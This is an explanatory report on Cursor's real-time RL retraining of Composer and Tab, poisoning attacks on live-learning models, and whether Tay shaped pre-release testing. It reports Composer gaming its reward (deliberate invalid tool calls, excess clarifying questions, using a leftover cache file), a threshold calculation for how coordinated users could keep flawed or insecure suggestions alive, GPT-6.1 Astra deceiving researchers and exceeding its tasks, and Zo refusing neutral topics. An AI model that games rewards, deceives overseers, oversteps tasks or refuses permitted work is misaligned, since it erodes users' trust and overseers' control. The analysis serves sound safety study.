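*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its Composer model in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's work with the current version. Software in the users' editors records how they respond, and Cursor converts the responses into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights, then tests the new version and releases it if the results show no significant decline. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates the account to 26 March.

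This is batch retraining with a gated update, although Cursor calls it "real-time RL". Other developers usually take weeks or months over each cycle.

Cursor hasn't published a full list of the actions that count as reward for Composer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from a few weeks after the launch of Composer 2, research lead Federico Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. The measures in Cursor's A/B test give a better idea of what the company values. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster.

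These are modest gains, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many users or cycles the figures cover. Live training was also a small part of how Cursor built the model. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped run the training, calls live training the "cherry on top". Composer learned mainly in simulated coding sessions, where it can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and learn from the differences, whereas a real user's request gives it only one attempt. Cassano adds that live training can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback.

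### What the release tests measure

The only test that Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its typical task has a vague request of about 390 characters and a reference solution that changes 181 lines. Comparable public tests have longer descriptions and need changes of only 7 to 10 lines. Cursor also runs smaller tests of how well the model follows instructions and handles ambiguous requests and interruptions. One checks that it doesn't edit code when the user has only asked a question.

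A version that had become generally worse at programming would probably do badly on these tests. The tests are less likely to reveal a rare fault in one kind of program, because a few hundred tasks might never trigger it. The five-hour cycle also leaves little time for people to try each version by hand, which is how some of OpenAI's testers noticed that the GPT-4o update felt wrong.

### Scoring well without helping

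Live training can go wrong even when users aren't hostile. Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when Composer learned to score well without doing what users wanted, a problem known as reward hacking.

Composer calls tools to read files, run commands and so on. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. As a made-up example, if a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, trying a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected score of −0.4, whereas an invalid call avoids the penalty by getting the example discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

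The other fault was harder to recognise because a clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of replies containing edits fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether any of the affected versions had passed the release tests.

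Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users have work to finish and will object. It writes that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition". That condition is hard to meet. Composer's rewards failed to meet it at least twice, and GPT-4o's thumbs-up signal captured what users wanted only in the sense that they liked being flattered.

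The same problem occurs in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a program. In one case, it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Here too, Cursor found the behavior with monitoring tools, but no user was waiting for the result.

### Why trolls have less scope

MegaHAL could later reuse the words of an insult that someone typed to it. Tab users instead provide feedback by accepting or rejecting the model's suggestions. Hostile users can influence those suggestions through the code they have open, but accepting a suggestion can only reinforce something the model already writes.

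Most other users also have a practical reason to reject bad output, because they want their programs to run. If a corrupted version of Tab began to suggest insults, users would reject them, and those rejections would go into the next update a couple of hours later. Open conversation has no comparable standard of success, and some people are delighted when a chatbot says something vile.

A troll would also gain less from the attack. Tay posted its replies publicly under Microsoft's name, but a code suggestion appears in one person's editor. A successful attacker would have to wait for a stranger to receive the bad suggestion and complain about it.

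### What a coordinated group could still do

The corrective effect of honest users depends on their noticing that something is wrong. Suppose that attackers make up a share $a$ of the people who see a certain suggestion and always accept it, while honest users accept it with probability $q$. The overall acceptance rate is $a + (1-a)q$. Under the simplified Tab reward, training favours showing the suggestion once this rate exceeds 25%, which requires

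$$a > \frac{0.25-q}{1-q}$$

If honest users always reject the suggestion, more than a quarter of the people who see it have to be attackers for it to survive. If honest users accept it 20% of the time, 6.25% is enough. If they accept it more than 25% of the time, the suggestion can survive without attackers once the model has started making it. Code that works but has a hidden security flaw could easily fall into this last group.

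The shares are of the people who see that suggestion, not of all Cursor users. Attackers would need 250,000 requests to make up 1% of Tab's traffic for an hour and a half, but they could far more easily become the majority of people working with an obscure piece of software. As with MegaHAL's empty contexts, few other people would then see the result unless the software later became popular.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, tested this kind of attack on a code completion system they built, which kept learning from its users. A small number of crafted examples made it suggest insecure code, advertisements and malicious software libraries, and the defences they examined were ineffective. They list Cursor among the tools that collect feedback from consenting users, and point out that an attacker needs only some accounts that agree to share data. However, the attackers in their tests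 could submit corrected versions of the suggested code, which is more powerful feedback than the yes or no that Cursor describes for Tab.

Hillel and colleagues showed that ratings alone can be enough to train a model to write insecure code, and a release test of overall ability could miss the change. But they trained their model in a single offline run. Cursor retrains its model repeatedly, so later cycles of honest feedback might weaken a planted flaw, or strengthen it if users kept accepting the flawed code.

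Cursor's two write-ups don't report any attacks or mention a filter for hostile user accounts. Not mentioning a filter is only weak evidence that Cursor had none, because publishing the details would help attackers.

### Shared weights and personal notes

Many assistants that appear to learn from their users only save notes about them, and each note affects only that user. If a programmer has told an assistant to use short variable names, deleting the saved preference removes its effect. But when the programmer rejects a Tab suggestion, the rejection can contribute to an update of the weights that all Tab users share, and the model contains no separate record of it to delete.

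Systems can also pass one user's input to others without changing any weights. Sun and colleagues attacked a second code generator, which kept a shared store of examples from earlier users and added the relevant ones to each new request. The attackers' examples reached other people through the model's context, much as a planted reply did in SimSimi.

Jackson and colleagues write that they are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, a middle ground between a personal memory and fully shared weights. If each organisation had its own weights, a hostile employee could affect only colleagues, but fewer honest users would offset that person's influence.

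### Grok Build and other products in 2026

It is unclear whether Cursor kept the five-hour cycle after its change of owner. Cassano confirmed in the spring of 2026 that Cursor was updating its model from live use every few hours. He expected the interval to lengthen eventually, because agents were taking on longer tasks and users would take longer to judge the results. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 describes only simulated training.

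Cursor then began working on more general models. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) quotes Cursor as calling Grok 4.5 the first model it had built "for more than software engineering". In July, SpaceXAI had still not said whether it would buy Cursor. Cursor later announced that the acquisition was complete.

Bonifacic says that Grok Build keeps the software around the model that made Cursor popular, while Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes a rebuilt agent architecture. Neither report establishes how SpaceX trains the models. If SpaceX applied the same retraining cycle to a general chatbot, it would lose much of the protection it gets from users needing code that works.

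Cursor appears to be the only product in 2026 with a published technical account of updating shared weights from live use this quickly. The nearest candidate is Grok. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reports Elon Musk's announcement in February that the model would improve every week from use and feedback. But Basenor is a vendor's blog, and weekly improvements could come from new instructions or better software around the model as well as from new weights.

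RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* presents an open-source toolkit that lets other developers copy Cursor's method. The toolkit trains a coding model on the suggestions users accept and reject, then uses an A/B test to decide whether to deploy it. Some users receive the updated model during training, because their reactions provide the next round of data. The test therefore protects the wider public, but these users see the model's mistakes before anyone has checked it.

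## Why developers check updates before release, and whether Tay is the reason

Few companies retrain a model as often as Cursor did. Most large developers keep a chatbot's weights frozen for weeks or months and test each new version before releasing it. A popular explanation is that they do this to avoid repeating Microsoft's mistake with Tay.

That story combines three claims: that Tay changed Microsoft, that it became a standard teaching example, and that it made the industry check updates before release. Each needs its own evidence. If Tay caused the checks, we would expect many of them to look for damage done by trolls, and developers to have had few other reasons for testing.

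### What developers check

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI described several points at which it can stop or change a model. The first is the training data. In the GPT-5 system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it filters data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to keep out harmful material, such as sexual content involving children.

Tests of dangerous capabilities come later. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with a "High" level of such a capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

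GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra lists stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This evaluation checks whether the model does what its developers intend, and a model that fails it isn't released even to OpenAI's own staff.

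OpenAI would also like some checks to happen earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on the framework.

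Developers can also release updates gradually and reverse them. OpenAI tried the flattering GPT-4o update on a small share of users first and kept an older version that it could restore. It also sells access to versions of its models labeled by date, so a business can keep using the version it tested.

Most of these checks have little to do with trolls. A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous even if none of its training data came from trolls. OpenAI's system cards report how well a model avoids producing hateful content when users ask for it, which is the closest thing to a test for another Tay.

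### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. It scrapped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) lists the reported faults: the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

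The public had never talked to GPT-6.1 Astra. Conversations with earlier models may have been in its training data, but these reports contain no claim that hostile users caused its faults. The pre-release check stopped a problem that apparently arose in OpenAI's own training.

The faults were especially serious because the main expected improvement was the ability to work without human help. An agent that ignores the limits of its task can do a lot of damage before anyone checks its work. Tay could post vile messages, but it couldn't use somebody's email account or delete files.

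In April 2025 OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Seventeen months later, it stopped a release because of bad test results. This suggests that the company had become stricter, though two decisions about very different faults are a small sample. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

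Tests for deception and overreach might miss a version that trolls had corrupted. A model could stay within its tasks, answer its developers honestly and still tell a stranger that left-handed people are thieves. Only the tests for hateful content might catch that.

### What Microsoft did after Tay

Tay is more likely to have influenced Microsoft than any other company. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, appeared on the messaging app Kik in December 2016 and later on several other services. Like Tay, it was related to XiaoIce. In March 2017 the Microsoft researcher Xuedong Huang told a conference that "Tay is gone" and presented Zo as the company's new chatbot for young adults.

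The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz in 2018 that Zo would discuss Christianity but refused to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, however neutral. She called Zo politically correct "to the worst possible extreme".

The blocks didn't always work, or hadn't all been in place from the start. In July 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was violent. Microsoft may have blocked the subject because of that remark, much as someone there apparently gave Tay a fixed answer about Gamergate during its first day. Later that month Zo told Business Insider that Windows 10 was Microsoft's latest attempt at spyware, which a list of sensitive religious and political topics wouldn't have caught.

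Zo's topic blocks are good evidence that Microsoft worried about what its chatbot might say, but they don't show how the company tested updates. A topic block acts on the conversation and works the same way however often the model behind it changes. Such blocks weren't new, since Tay had one for the death of Eric Garner. Zo stayed online in some form until September 2019.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* that the Tay episode had "really influenced our design principles" (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). He wanted Microsoft to take responsibility, foresee attacks, and work out how to test an AI system and make sure it "does not lose control". That could include testing every update, but Nadella didn't mention updates.

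In 2019 Diana Kelley, a senior security executive at Microsoft, called learning from Tay "a really important part" of expanding a team's knowledge, and she connected this with the team's diversity. People with more varied backgrounds may well think of more ways to attack a chatbot, which would help with red-teaming, where testers act as attackers. Red-teaming before launch is useful, but it doesn't protect against what the chatbot learns afterwards unless testers repeat it for each new version.

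Microsoft was less open about Tay in its written advice for chatbot developers. Microsoft (2018) announced the guidelines in a post by Lili Cheng, who had directed the lab that developed Tay. She credited lessons from Comic Chat, a chat program she worked on in the 1990s, and from more recent tools "such as Cortana and Zo", but did not mention Tay. She can hardly have forgotten it, and a company advising customers has an obvious reason not to bring up its worst failure, so her silence is only weak evidence against Tay's influence.

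Some of Cheng's advice reads like a response to Tay anyway. She told developers to guard against abuse, and wrote that a bot for ordering pizza should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. She also recommended Microsoft's classifiers for offensive text and a tool for tracing the causes of errors. The tracing tool is the most relevant to updates, because an operator who knows when a fault began also knows which old version is safe to restore. But Cheng didn't discuss retraining or what to test before releasing a new version.

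Microsoft's other material on the guidelines has a similar emphasis. *Responsible bots* presents them as a way to design a bot that builds trust in the company behind it, and also reminds developers to consider security and safety. Microsoft (2019) later gave examples of how it had applied the ten guidelines internally.

The best case that Tay had a wider effect on Microsoft comes from a journalist's April 2020 feature in ITPro, *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* It calls Tay a wake-up call for a company that had few internal rules for developing AI. It describes a progression from an article Nadella wrote about AI three months after the shutdown to Aether, an ethics committee that could only advise, and then to the Office of Responsible AI, which could enforce policies. Natasha Crampton, the head of that office, discusses its work at length in the feature, but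 none of her quoted remarks mentions Tay.

Crampton's office reviewed projects with sensitive uses, such as systems that could deny somebody a loan or cause psychological harm. Because the review looked at what a product was for, it could miss a new version of an approved chatbot that served the same purpose but behaved much worse. The office was still piloting its standard four years after Tay, and Crampton did not expect it to cover the whole company until 2021.

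The evidence that Tay influenced Microsoft is strong, mainly because the chief executive said it did and had little to gain by inventing it. He and his colleagues described paying more attention to attacks, offensive content and responsibility. The evidence that Tay changed how Microsoft approves updates is much weaker. The lessons also did not prevent another embarrassment. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users, and within two weeks the company had limited conversations to five exchanges.

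### Tay as a teaching example

Tay became a standard example. MITRE lists it in its catalogue of attacks, ISACA cites it as a real case of data poisoning, and Weeks and colleagues used it to introduce their experiments on retraining with hostile data.

People draw different lessons from Tay. Harvard's *Garbage In, Flaming Dumpster Fire Out* warns against relying too much on machine learning and on training data that people generate. Harvard's other article, *TayTweets with Trolls*, focuses more on crowds, which may contribute data out of malice or for amusement, and adds that Twitter gave malicious users a public reward. A developer who accepted the first lesson would clean the training data, and one who accepted the second might move the chatbot to a private app, but neither would necessarily start testing updates.

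In 2021 Emily Dinan of Facebook's AI laboratory and her colleagues named a type of harm after Tay, the "Instigator (Tay) effect", in which a chatbot itself produces harmful content. Their definition doesn't require the chatbot to have learned anything from users, so a frozen model could show the effect in its first conversation. Facebook's parent company, Meta, released BlenderBot 3 a year later with defences against trolls. Some Meta researchers clearly had Tay in mind when they thought about safety, but this doesn't show that Tay was why Meta retrained the chatbot offline.

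The best evidence from outside research laboratories comes from interviews that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2020. Of the 28 organisations they asked about attacks on machine learning, more worried about data poisoning than about any other attack. The researchers thought Tay's fame might be the reason. One financial technology company said it feared that an attack like the one on Tay would make its system give customers inappropriate recommendations.

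Tay had made at least one company worry about its own product. But four years after Tay, 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

### Reasons that don't depend on Tay

Developers would have good reasons to test updates even if all their users were honest. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it is trained on something new. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers, and then to add two. It quickly lost the old sums as it learned the new ones, because the new training changed the same weights.

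A chatbot that trains on a day of conversations about football could get worse at arithmetic in the same way. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing old training data with the new, but they have to test the old skills to see whether that was enough. A test for forgetting won't necessarily stop a troll, however. Metales and Grabenheinrich used one to undo harmful updates to their model, but the model still learned lies.

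Testing also costs too much to repeat after every message. If a model gives a harmful reply to a fraction $p$ of test questions, the chance that $n$ questions will reveal at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fraction $p$ of a chatbot's replies are harmful, the developer needs to ask about $3/p$ questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, that means about 30,000 questions, which is few compared with the millions of replies a version will write over the next month. But if a chatbot updated its weights after every message, it would have to write 30,000 test replies for each reply it gave a user to check every update this way. Nobody could read them all, so the developer would have to rely on an automatic judge.

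Frequent updates also make faults harder to reproduce. An engineer investigating a complaint needs the weights that produced the bad reply. If they have changed several thousand times since, the engineer may not be able to reproduce the reply or tell whether a repair worked. Saving every version would solve this for a small model, but would take an enormous amount of storage for a large one.

Privacy is another reason for a delay, because a model that has learned from one person's messages may repeat them to another. In 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined the developer of the chatbot Iruda 103.3 million won for training it, without proper consent, on private messages from users of the company's other apps. Users had reported replies that seemed to contain real people's names and addresses. Iruda's developer could take as long as it wanted to remove such details before the launch, but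 a chatbot that learned live would need to recognise them within seconds.

Software companies had learned to be careful with updates well before Tay's release in 2016. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Trying new code on a small share of traffic first and keeping the old version ready was already a standard way to limit this kind of damage. Engineers could apply it to a chatbot without having heard of Tay.

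Even checks designed to block hostile training data are older than Tay. In 2008, eight years before Microsoft launched Tay, Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of a spam filter's training messages could make the filter useless. One of their defences was to train the filter with and without each new message and reject any message that made its results noticeably worse. Microsoft's 2019 security guidance on machine learning, which bears more directly on updates than its other advice after Tay, lists this test among the defences against poisoned data. It also recommends watching for sudden changes in the training data from day to day.

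Developers were also filtering language before Tay. IBM's question-answering program Watson began to use profanity after its developers gave it Urban Dictionary, a collection of slang that anyone can add to. By 2013 IBM had added a swear filter. Cleverbot also had a filter for users' lines before Tay.

### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

Regulators had their own reasons for controlling updates. In the United States, medical device makers have long needed a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under that rule, software that kept learning could need repeated clearances.

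In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan as a way around this. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

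The plans therefore relaxed a pre-release check that was decades older than Tay. The FDA based its 2019 proposal on its existing rules about modified devices, and the proposal doesn't mention Tay. Patients don't usually try to corrupt the software that reads their scans, so a chatbot corrupted by its users would have been an odd starting point.

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. Suppose a program sends more police officers to one district, the officers record more crime there because they are there to see it, and the program then learns from their records. It will send even more officers next time, although nobody has tried to mislead it. Engineers at Google warned about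 loops of this general kind in December 2015, three months before Tay. Article 15(5) covers deliberate poisoning.

Developers don't have to comply with either paragraph yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An ordinary chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system under the Act anyway, so Article 15 can't explain why companies were already testing chatbots in 2022.

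Neither the Act's articles nor the recitals explaining them mention Tay. Members of the European Parliament proposed more than 3,000 amendments during the negotiations, so someone may have mentioned Tay, but a passing reference would not show that Tay shaped the rule.

Other parts of the Act do affect companies that make large language models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal requirements, including the Act's requirements for the models it covers. The company uses its Preparedness Framework to go beyond the law where it chooses. Some of the current checks may therefore exist because the law requires them. But OpenAI published the first version of the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, before the Act came into force.

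### Whether Tay caused the industry's gates

The evidence that Tay led developers to check updates before release is weak. It is mostly the order of events, since Tay failed in 2016 and the best-known chatbots of the 2020s had frozen weights. But those chatbots also used neural networks that were far larger and more expensive to train and test than any used for conversation before. The cost alone could have kept developers from updating them after every message.

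Developers may have learned from Tay without saying so. An engineer who remembered the headlines might have rejected a proposal for live learning without anyone writing down why. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI since 2019, so its staff had plenty of chances to pass on what they learned from Tay. A design document showing that developers rejected live learning because of Tay would be good evidence, as would several engineers' independent recollections of such a decision. OpenAI's public reasons for checking updates before release are dangerous capabilities, misuse and misalignment.

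Things would also probably have gone much the same way without Tay. Developers would still have had to deal with forgetting, private data and the cost of testing, and some would have known about the attacks on spam filters. Users in Thailand had already shown with SimSimi what could happen to a chatbot that accepted their replies. Tay probably made some teams more cautious about letting chatbots learn from strangers, and it gave them a quick way to explain the danger to managers who had never heard of data poisoning. Some teams may have added filters and tests sooner as a result.

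A company worried about trolls might well feel safer updating a coding tool like Cursor every few hours than a public chatbot. But code is also easier to test than conversation, so comparing Cursor with ordinary chatbots can't show whether its shorter update cycle is due to fear of another Tay or to practical differences.
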